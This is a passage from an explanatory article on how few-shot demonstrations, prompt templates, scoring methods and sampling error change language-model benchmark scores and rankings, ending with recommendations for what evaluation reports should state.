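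### GPT-4 and Claude 2 on GSM8K

In 2023, Anthropic reported a zero-shot score of 88.0% on GSM8K for Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4's scores with eight examples and with none, but they could not test Claude 2 with eight because they did not have API access to it.

| Comparison | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 8-shot, Claude 2 zero-shot | 92.1 | 88.0 | GPT-4 by 4.1 |
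| Both zero-shot | 83.9 | 88.0 | Claude 2 by 4.1 |
| Both 8-shot | 92.1 | not tested | unknown |

GPT-4 gained 8.2 points from the change of setup, which turned Claude 2's 4.1-point lead into a 4.1-point deficit. Claude 2 would have stayed ahead if eight demonstrations had raised its own score by more than 4.1 points. The zero-shot comparison is fairer than the mixed one, but Anthropic ran its tests separately from Zheng and colleagues, and they may have worded their prompts differently.

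A developer can unintentionally produce the same error by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it had its best prompt and all the other models kept their default prompts.

### A reversal on HellaSwag

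Using the same number of demonstrations for both models removes this error, but the winner can still depend on which number the evaluator picks. Zheng and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made from it by instruction tuning. These are their HellaSwag scores, in percent:

| Demonstrations | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Lead of code-davinci-002 |
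|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | −14.1 |
| 1 | 56.4 | 64.9 | −8.5 |
| 10 | 73.4 | 66.4 | +7.0 |

Instruction tuning made the model much better at choosing the continuation of a passage if we go by the zero-shot scores, but worse if we go by the 10-shot scores. Each comparison is fair in the sense that both models had the same number of demonstrations.

The answer format probably explains part of the reversal. Zheng and colleagues scored generated text, and if their program found no option letter, it took the first character of the output as the answer. A base model without demonstrations can easily lose points under that rule. But code-davinci-002 gained another 17.0 points between one demonstration and ten, while text-davinci-002 gained 1.5. The scores don't show whether one demonstration was too few to establish the format or the base model got something else from the other nine.

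Changing the kind of demonstration can also reorder models. Among the five OpenAI models that Zheng and colleagues tested on BBH, GPT-3.5 Turbo came third with answer-only demonstrations and last with chain-of-thought ones. On MMLU, the same change moved code-davinci-002 from second place to fourth. GPT-4 came first in each of these tests by more than 6 points.

### Sampling error and setup effects

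A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give the usual formula for the 95% margin of a score S on N questions:

margin = 1.96 × √(S × (1 − S) ÷ N).

For Claude 2's 88.0% on the 1,319 GSM8K questions, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,319) ≈ 0.9 points. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. That gives about 1.2 points for the mixed comparison between GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 1.4 for the zero-shot one.

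GPT-4's 4.1-point lead is therefore 3.5 standard errors, and Claude 2's 4.1-point lead is 3.0. Both leads are statistically significant, although a different model is ahead in each case. A significance test can show whether a result would probably hold on other questions of the same kind, but it doesn't account for the two models having different prompts.

The table gives the sampling margins for two models that both score around 80%.

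| Benchmark | Questions | 95% margin of one score | 95% margin of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | ±6.1 | ±8.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | ±5.6 | ±7.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 |
| BBH | 6,511 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | ±0.7 | ±0.9 |

The margins of error on the gap between the two models' scores are somewhat too wide, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Correcting this requires each model's answer to each question, which published totals don't include.

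Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but not the effect of the setup. On MMLU, a 3-point gap is far outside the sampling margin, but in the template test described earlier, changing the labels to "Q:" and "A:" lowered Llama 2-70B's score by 3.0 points and moved it from third to fifth among seven models. On a benchmark as small as HumanEval, a difference of that size can fall within sampling error.

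A reader can ignore a difference in setup when the gap between two models' scores is clearly larger than the biggest effect that difference has had on similar models, plus the sampling margin. Based on the shot-count effects that Zheng and colleagues measured, the gap should be more than about 3 points on MMLU if one model gets three demonstrations and the other gets five, and at least 7 points on GSM8K if one gets five and the other gets eight. The 4.1-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 is too small, since going from zero to eight demonstrations changed GPT-4's score by twice that much.

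### Rankings that stayed stable

Small changes in the number of examples rarely reorder models by more than chance would. On MMLU, the five OpenAI models ranked in the same order with three examples as with five. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 led code-davinci-002 by 1.0 point with five examples and trailed it by 0.8 with eight, but both gaps were within the sampling margin. On ARC-Challenge, the order was the same with no examples as with one. With five, code-davinci-002 moved ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.1 points, and with 25 it led by only 0.8.

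In the more recent *LiveClin* results from Wang and colleagues, all nine models ranked in the same order with zero, one and three demonstrations. The three medical models lost points when demonstrations were added, but not enough to change their ranks. Some leads became very small. GPT-5's lead over the open model InternVL 3.5 fell from 1.1 points with no demonstrations to 0.2 points with three. With 1,407 cases, neither lead is distinguishable from a tie.

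Rankings can also stay similar when a change in format greatly lowers the scores. Madaan and colleagues compared the standard MMLU format with the cloze format, which uses the answer texts instead of the letters. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in the cloze format, but across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92.

Even with a correlation of 0.92, models with similar scores can change places. Scores in one format account for about 85% of the variance in the other (0.92² ≈ 0.85). If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a cloze score predicted from a standard one would typically be off by about 6 points (15 × √0.15). The models ranged from 0.5 to 236 billion weights, and almost any format will separate the smallest from the largest. Models of similar ability are much harder to rank, as with the seven mid-sized models whose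 HellaSwag ranks changed across nine setups.

### Official scores and re-runs

An outside evaluator who follows a developer's published settings may still get a different score. Zheng and colleagues checked this for GPT-4 and for Meta's two largest base models at the time. Each cell lists the official score, then the re-run score. The earlier GPT-4 score on MATH is from Microsoft researchers.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | LLaMA-65B | Llama 2-70B |
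|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 86.4 / 83.7 | 63.4 / 60.1 | 68.9 / 67.8 |
| GSM8K, 5-shot for GPT-4, 8-shot for the others | 92.0 / 91.6 | 50.9 / 53.6 | 56.8 / 56.4 |
| MATH, 4-shot | 42.5 / 38.6 | 10.6 / 2.6 | 13.5 / 3.7 |
| BBH, 3-shot | – | 43.5 / 58.2 | 51.2 / 65.0 |
| TriviaQA, 1-shot | – | 84.5 / 73.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 |

GPT-4's two scores differed by at most 3.9 points on the eight benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues compared. OpenAI had not published its prompts or demonstrations, so an exact match was unlikely. For Meta's models, the two scores differed by up to 14.7 points on the benchmarks in the table. They differed by even more on HumanEval, but the two sides had used different temperatures for that benchmark.

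Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences for Meta's models to prompt sensitivity. They argue that the MATH prompt was sound because it gave GPT-4 a score close to the official one. That is reasonable for MATH, but a simpler explanation for BBH may be that Meta used answer-only demonstrations. The re-runs used chain-of-thought demonstrations, which added 12 to 19 points on BBH for the OpenAI models, and Meta's scores are lower than the re-runs by about that much. The appendix labels both sets of scores as chain-of-thought and does not discuss this possibility.

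The two Meta models' scores changed by similar amounts. On BBH, the re-runs added 13.8 points to Llama 2-70B's score and 14.7 to the other model's, so Llama 2-70B's lead hardly changed, from 7.7 points to 6.8. On TriviaQA, both models lost about 11 points and the lead went from 0.5 points to 0.6. Llama 2-70B therefore comes out ahead on both benchmarks whether a reader takes both models' scores from Meta or from Zheng and colleagues.

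When the sources are combined, which model comes out ahead depends on which Llama 2-70B score is used. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.8% on BBH in tests by Zheng and colleagues. That is 12.6 points above Meta's official 51.2% for Llama 2-70B, but 1.2 points below the 65.0% from the re-run.

### Missing settings and conflicting scores

Readers often can't tell whether two published scores used the same setup. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the 50,461 groups, the temperature, the maximum output length or both were missing. They did not check how often the shot count or the demonstrations were missing.

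Developers documented these two settings less often than outside evaluators did. In 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators documented 16.6% of the settings on average, and the developers documented none.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same metric for the same pair, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points for accuracy. This threshold does not account for chance, and on a benchmark with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it.

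Conflicts seem to be much rarer on MMLU-Pro. Reuel and colleagues found conflicting scores for six of the 166 models that two or more organizations had reported on. In their example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.

They don't identify the cause or specify which Llama 3.2 model was used. Meta released versions with 1 to 90 billion weights, so the two scores may come from models of very different sizes, in which case they don't conflict. If both scores come from the same model, possible causes include the shot count, the template, the answer extraction and a length limit that cut off the reasoning.

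Name matching could have created other conflicts. The names of models, benchmarks and metrics vary between sources, so Reuel and colleagues used a program to match them. They checked 200 names of each kind and found that the program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. They acknowledge that treating two benchmarks as one can inflate the number of conflicts. By design, the program also treats compressed copies of a model as the original, although compression can lower a score.

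Three organizations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues say the setup is the likely reason, but don't say which part of it. Many strong models score between those two figures, so GPT-5's rank among them depends on which source the reader uses.

### Newer models and the scoring method

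The models in the GPT-4 and HellaSwag examples are out of date, but the ranking of newer models can also change with the setup. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 3,679 multiple-choice questions. The 26 setups were all zero-shot and differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method.

Four models came first in at least one setup. Gemma 4 31B won 16 setups, with a median lead of 4.9 points, and Qwen3-14B won eight, with a median lead of 2.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B won one setup by one question, and Mixtral 8x7B won one by three questions, so those two wins mean little.

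The option labels determined which of the two main winners came first. Gemma won under all six orders of the options when the labels were letters, and Qwen won under all six when the labels were digits and the prompt was otherwise the same. When the harness compared the probabilities of the answer texts, Gemma fell to ninth or tenth place, and Mixtral, eleventh in the standard setup, was nearly tied with Llama 3.3 for first.

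Parupudi also reports that neighboring models in the ranking tie on the questions that each model answers either always correctly or always wrongly across the 26 setups. These ties are not very surprising, because only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions qualify for each pair, and a question that a model gets right under all 26 setups is probably very easy. The ties are therefore weak evidence about which model is better on the remaining questions.

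The results don't show how much of the reordering comes from format, because Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers the program could not read. A model that answers "B" when the options are labeled with digits may lose the point even if it picked the right option. Demonstrations would show which kind of label to use, so they might reduce the differences, but the study did not include any.

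Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of instability comes mostly from the scoring. They tested models with 12 templates on each benchmark and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second model as judge. For each pair of templates, they then calculated the correlation between the two model rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives 0.8.

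| Benchmark | Models | Usual scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the judge, the rankings on ARC-Challenge were almost independent of the template. This stability may have come from letting the models write out their answers rather than from the judge itself. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge scored written answers, while the usual method compared the probabilities of the options. The MATH results support this explanation, because a rule-based program that scored written answers and recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

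Even with the judge, the correlation on GPQA-Diamond was 0.50, which means that the models' order often changed. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark. The model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from the model's answers rather than from the scoring.

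The judge is also part of the setup, and changing it can change which model wins. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judges' instructions never changed the model rankings on MT-Bench but changed them a great deal on SQuAD v2, a reading test with reference answers. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), models play a doctor who questions a simulated patient. Different judges scored the same conversations and mostly agreed on the ranking. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first with every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash, which put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead. With only 50 tasks, the two models may be too close for any judge to separate reliably.

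### Developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI found little sign of setup effects on GPQA-Diamond when it compared its own scores with those reported by eight developers, using the best model it had tested from each.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
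| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The largest difference is 2.8 points, and both columns put the eight models in the same order. Epoch AI tested each difference and found none statistically significant. That test could easily miss a real difference, because its standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions even though both columns are based on the same 198 questions. The small differences and identical order are better evidence that the columns agree.

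The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, and Mistral's figure comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Epoch AI's own runs were zero-shot, so the agreement doesn't show whether few-shot scores would match as well. Scores on this task may also be unusually easy to reproduce, since the models reason before answering and only have to give a letter.

Even GPQA-Diamond scores can differ for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI believes that different settings caused the gap, but it could not determine which ones because those who run benchmarks often don't publish the prompt and temperature.

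## How should few-shot results be produced and reported?

Drawing new demonstrations for every test question is usually the best way to compare models, if the benchmark has enough solved examples. If it doesn't, evaluators can use one carefully chosen set or, better, average the results over several. In either case, they should report enough detail for a reader to rebuild the prompt. Some evaluators prefer to omit demonstrations, or to train every model on the task before testing it.

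### One fixed setup for everyone

The easiest way to make few-shot scores comparable is for all evaluators to use the same setup. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, wrote such a standard for testing base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They wanted to end discrepancies like the one between published ARC-Challenge scores for two Llama models. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed 59.4% for Llama 2 13B and 60.2% for Llama 3 8B, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 demonstrations, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and Meta used answer letters.

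The standard fixes the test questions, the template, the scoring and five demonstrations per benchmark. It also requires a space before each option letter. In Llama 2's vocabulary, an "A" at the start of a line is a different token from an "A" after a space, so without the space the list would use a different token from the one the model has to produce.

Even with five demonstrations, weak base models often can't answer with a letter. Falcon-7B scored 25.3% on ARC-Easy with letters, which is about chance, but 80.6% in the cloze format. The standard therefore requires testing every model in both formats and using the higher score.

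MMLU already had fixed demonstrations. For the other benchmarks, Gu and colleagues picked them by hand from the training questions:

1. Read the first ten training questions.
2. Skip any that are ambiguous or inappropriate.
3. Skip questions whose answer label has come up too often, and choose varied topics.
4. If fewer than seven good questions remain, read the next ten.
5. Reorder the questions so that the first five cover the answer labels, and use those five.

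To see how much the choice of demonstrations still mattered, they replaced three of the five with others that followed the same rules. Each cell gives the original score, then the score with the new set, in percent.

| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 63.4 / 62.7 | 40.4 / 39.4 | 68.9 / 69.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0 / 83.4 | 57.8 / 55.2 | 77.5 / 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 80.6 / 80.5 | 62.2 / 61.6 | 79.3 / 80.9 |
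| Gemma 2 2B | 84.3 / 83.9 | 68.8 / 68.8 | 78.5 / 79.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 78.8 | 81.6 / 82.4 |

Eleven of the 15 scores changed by less than 1 point. The largest change was a 2.6-point drop for Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, or 13 of its 500 questions. Llama 3 8B's score rose by 1.6 points, so the gap between the two models grew from 19.4 points to 23.6. These models are too far apart for a shift of about 4 points to change their order, but it could reverse the order of two closer models.

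Gu and colleagues also averaged the original score with the scores from three variants of the setup, and the average was never more than 1.4 points from the original. This makes the setup look more stable than it is, because the average includes the original score and lets gains and losses cancel out. The test also kept two of the five demonstrations, so a completely new set might change the scores more.

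Once someone has chosen the demonstrations, a fixed setup takes little work to use. But the standard covers only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't apply to GSM8K or other tests with written reasoning.

The main objection to a fixed setup is that it may suit some models better than others. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) gives an extreme example from NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. With one prompt format, a model from Anthropic scored 67.3%, while BLOOM, an open model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. Gu and colleagues reply that a standard should not be tailored to a model's peculiarities, and that developers should build models that can handle any reasonable prompt. That is a fair answer for a model that fails with one kind of option label, but it is less convincing for the 2-point shifts in the table, which affect ordinary models.

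Fixing the demonstrations also hides how much scores depend on them. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025), a test of efficient reasoning, fixes one list of demonstrations for each dataset and shot count and uses it for every model "to eliminate sampling variance". A model's repeated scores will then agree, but they all contain the same deviation e(D) from the model's average over possible sets, and they don't show how large that deviation is.

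### Several demonstration sets

Running the benchmark with several sets of examples and averaging the scores reduces this deviation and lets you estimate its size. HELM used three random sets for each dataset, chosen to cover the different classes in classification tasks. For 24 of 28 models, the median difference between the scores from the best and worst sets was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

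On NaturalQuestions with a source passage, however, the median difference was 0.173. The largest GPT-3 model had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets. An evaluator who used only the first set would have reported 0.376 instead of the average of 0.541, which has a standard error of about 0.08.

A more recent example is *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), which tested one-shot prompting on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% over five draws of the demonstration. The best draw beat the zero-shot prompt by 16.1 points, but the average over all five beat it by only 5.9, which was not statistically significant. Reporting only the best draw would have shown a large benefit that came mostly from luck.

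The drawback is that using three sets triples the number of model calls. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that testing one model on HELM could already take over $10,000 or 4,000 GPU hours. Three sets are also too few for a precise average. If scores vary between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of three sets has a standard error of 1.7 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take nine sets.

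Repeated runs don't always use different demonstrations. *Jais 3* (2026) evaluated its Arabic-centred model three times on each benchmark and reported the standard deviation, which was usually below 1 point. All three runs used identical prompts and differed only in the random seed, so the standard deviation covers randomness in text generation, not the choice of demonstrations.

Perlitz and colleagues used HELM's results to study how best to use a fixed number of model calls. With 3,000 calls, for example, an evaluator can test 1,000 questions with all three sets of few-shot examples, or 3,000 questions with one randomly chosen set each. The second approach gave more reliable comparisons between models and could cut the number of calls by more than half without losing reliability. Both approaches used the same three sets, so the gain probably came from covering more questions. Perlitz and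 colleagues expect a larger benefit from a bigger pool of sets.

### New demonstrations for every question

Li and colleagues found that scores varied by 7 to 12 points between demonstration sets. They propose drawing a new set for every question, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3 in 2020. Li and colleagues also vary the option labels, task description and prompt format from question to question, average over several runs, and explain why the method works.

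Take a benchmark with m questions, and let xₖ be 1 if the model answers question k correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

A = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) ÷ m.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the m variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If the average variance is v and the average covariance is c, then

Var(A) = v ÷ m + (1 − 1/m) × c.

The first term shrinks as the number of questions grows. The second approaches c, so adding questions can't reduce the variance below c.

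A shared demonstration set makes c positive because a set that suits the model raises its chances on many questions at once. Suppose half of all sets give the model a 63% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other half give it a 57% chance. The probability that it answers two given questions correctly is (0.63² + 0.57²) ÷ 2 = 0.3609 with a shared set and 0.60² = 0.36 with separate sets. The covariance is the difference, 0.0009, and its square root is 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

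With separate random sets, a lucky draw on one question has no effect on the next, so c = 0 and only the first term remains. These are the standard deviations of the score in this example, in points:

| Questions | One shared set | New set for every question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

On 1,000 questions, a single run that draws a new set of few-shot examples for each question is about as precise as the average of five runs that each use one set for all questions.

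Li and colleagues checked the theory by measuring the correlation between questions. Randomising each question separately reduced it from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on WinoGrande. The drop was expected, but the sizes of the correlations are puzzling. With the variance they report for HellaSwag, an average correlation of 0.457 would give scores a standard deviation of about 30 points, but changing the demonstrations produced a standard deviation of only 2 to 4 points in their earlier tests. The figures may come from a much more disruptive change to the prompt, or from a different way of averaging the correlations.

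They also counted how many runs it takes to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points. Their method needed about three runs, compared with about 6.5 for earlier methods. Part of this reduction comes from varying several parts of the prompt instead of one, so varying only the demonstrations might reduce the number of runs by less.

### How often the wrong model wins

A more stable score matters most when two models are close. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the weaker model comes out ahead because of the setup. If model A is truly better by δ, the two scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, and ρ is the correlation between them across setups, then

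P(reversal) = Φ(−δ ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a true lead of 3 points, standard deviations of 3 points and no correlation, the weaker model wins 24% of the time. Halving both standard deviations lowers this to 8%.

Nobody knows the true lead, so Li and colleagues plot this probability for leads from 0 to 40 points and measure the area under the curve. For a single pair of models, the area is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the gap between their scores. The table shows the average areas for pairs drawn from four models when only the demonstrations were randomised.

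| Benchmark | Shared set | New set for every question | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.0455 | 0.0407 | 11% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0652 | 0.0491 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.0876 | 0.0463 | 47% |
| BBH | 0.0877 | 0.0452 | 48% |

The formula for Var(A) may explain why the reductions differ so much. Li and colleagues used 100 questions each from WinoGrande and HellaSwag, but 100 from every subset of MMLU-Pro and BBH, so the latter two had more questions in total. With few questions, most of the variation comes from the first term, which new demonstrations don't reduce. In the invented example above, new demonstrations lower the standard deviation by 15% with 100 questions and by 54% with 1,000.

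HELM rejected the method because people who prompt a model in practice often have only a few examples and reuse them. Such a user can't tell from an average over thousands of sets how badly an unlucky set could perform. This is a good reason to also report the spread between sets, but it doesn't make a single shared set a better way to compare models.

Using new demonstrations for each question also has practical obstacles. GSM8K has thousands of solved training problems to draw from, but BBH has only three solutions per task, so an evaluator would have to write more. Software can process a shared set of demonstrations once and reuse the result for every question, but it can't do this if the demonstrations change. To make the test repeatable, the evaluator has to publish the random seed or a list of the demonstrations used with each question. Two models being compared should get the same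 demonstrations on the same question, so that neither gets more helpful ones.

### No demonstrations

A zero-shot test avoids the choice of demonstrations and is closer to how most people use instruction-tuned models. The evaluator asks the question directly, states the answer format and extracts the answer with a rule that fits that format. Cheng and colleagues showed with their corrected GSM8K scores that the extraction rule is essential. With a sound rule, zero-shot is a sensible default for instruction-tuned models, except on tasks with labels or rules that are hard to explain in an instruction.

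Zero-shot prompting is a poor choice for base models, which may know the answer but not give it in the expected form. Asking them to reason step by step doesn't solve this. Gu and colleagues tried various chain-of-thought prompts on MMLU, with and without demonstrations. These prompts raised the scores of instruction-tuned models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but tended to lower those of base models slightly.

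A base model learns to answer in a given format during training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU at many points in its training. When it had to answer with a letter, it did no better than guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores showed much earlier that it was learning the material. These tests used five demonstrations, and a zero-shot test would have given the model less help with the format.

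Zero-shot scores still depend on the rest of the setup. Gu and colleagues list four zero-shot scores for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge from different reports, ranging from 43.2% to 48.5%.

### The same training for every model

A few demonstrations can't make up for large differences in how much models have trained on a task. As defined in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), such training includes adding question-and-answer data to a base model's training text, or choosing the text by how much it raises benchmark scores, even if none of the actual test questions are used. The paper proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test.

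They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and compared models trained before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the formula

score = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r.

C is the computation used to train the model, c₀ is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

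With five demonstrations, the lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.5 points on each benchmark.

To check the method, the researchers created an artificial lead by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave the originals and the copies the same further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

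Other tests suggest that the newer models' lead on MMLU came more from the format than from knowledge. In the cloze format, the newer models had no significant lead on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. With answer letters, they led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag, and fine-tuning removed those leads too.

Scores after fine-tuning still rose steadily with the amount of computation used in the original training, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have hidden real differences between models. It could do so if it taught the task so thoroughly that their earlier training no longer mattered.

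The best argument for the method is that developers usually adapt a base model before anyone uses it, so the model's score after training on the task is more informative than its score before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the method to how organisers handled altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way rather than banning it.

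However, this training takes a lot of compute. Each model makes three passes over about 200 million tokens of mathematics data. A GSM8K run with 1,000 tokens per question processes about 1.3 million tokens, so the training processes roughly 450 times as many. The evaluator also needs access to the model's weights and a large set of suitable training data.

The result is also no longer a few-shot score of the released model. Someone who plans to prompt a base model as is will benefit from any relevant training it has already had, so they should look at the unadjusted score. The method is better suited to research comparing ways to train base models than to routine benchmark reports.

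### What a report has to state

None of these methods helps a reader who can't tell which one the evaluator used. Reuel and colleagues, who found that most published results lack basic settings, count two as the minimum for repeating an ordinary benchmark run: the temperature and the maximum output length. A few-shot score could meet this standard without stating how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Anvari, whose scores on forms changed with the choice of three demonstrations, recommends publishing the exact demonstrations. To rebuild the prompt and the score, a reader needs at least the following:

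- **Model:** the exact version, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, and any compression of its weights.
- **Questions:** the dataset version, the split, and how the evaluator picked the questions if the test didn't use all of them.
- **Demonstrations:** their number, full text and order, or a published file and the rule for selecting from it. If they change from question to question, the report should also give the random seed.
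- **Template:** the instruction, labels, blank lines and spaces, and any chat format.
- **Length limit:** the maximum prompt length and the number of prompts that the software cut short.
- **Scoring:** for probabilities, the text they belong to and any correction for length. For generated text, the temperature, the output limit, the stopping rule and the extraction rule.
- **Averaging:** whether questions or tasks count equally. On MMLU, this changed the scores that Gu and colleagues measured by up to 1.6 points.
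- **Runs:** their number, what changed between them, and how much the score varied.
- **Software:** the name and version of the harness.

The software version matters because published prompts can change, as the BBH demonstrations did when Suzgun and colleagues accepted corrections to them.

Here is an entry for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge, based on the setup and results that Gu and colleagues published:

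| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, base model, default numerical precision |
| Questions | ARC-Challenge, test split, all 1,172 questions |
| Demonstrations | 5, answer-only, the same for every question: the first five in the published OLMES file for ARC-Challenge, in that order |
| Answers in the demonstrations | "dry palms"; "The refrigerator door contains iron."; "converging of crustal plates."; "impact of an asteroid created dust that blocked the sunlight"; "the size of its appetite" |
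| Instruction | None |
| Length limit | 2,048 tokens, including the answer |
| Scoring | Cloze: log-probability of each answer text after the full prompt, minus its log-probability after a bare "Answer:"; the highest result counts as the model's answer |
| Text generation | None, so no temperature, output limit or extraction rule |
| Averaging | All questions count equally |
| Score | 54.2%, with a standard error of 1.5 points for the choice of questions |
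| Other format | 52.6% with answer letters; the standard counts the higher score |
| Runs | 1; no estimate of variation between demonstration sets |
| Software | OLMES reference code; add the version used |

The template completes the entry:

```
Question: [question from demonstration 1]
Answer: [answer from demonstration 1]

[demonstrations 2 to 5 in the same layout]

Question: [test question]
Answer: [answer text to be scored]
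```

The list of answers lets a reader check that a downloaded file contains the right demonstrations in the right order. The scoring line is just as necessary, because the label "ARC-Challenge, 5-shot" doesn't specify how the answers were scored. With the same model, questions and demonstrations, Gu and colleagues got 48.4% on 5-shot ARC-Challenge when they compared uncorrected probabilities, and 52.0% when they divided the log-probabilities by the number of characters.
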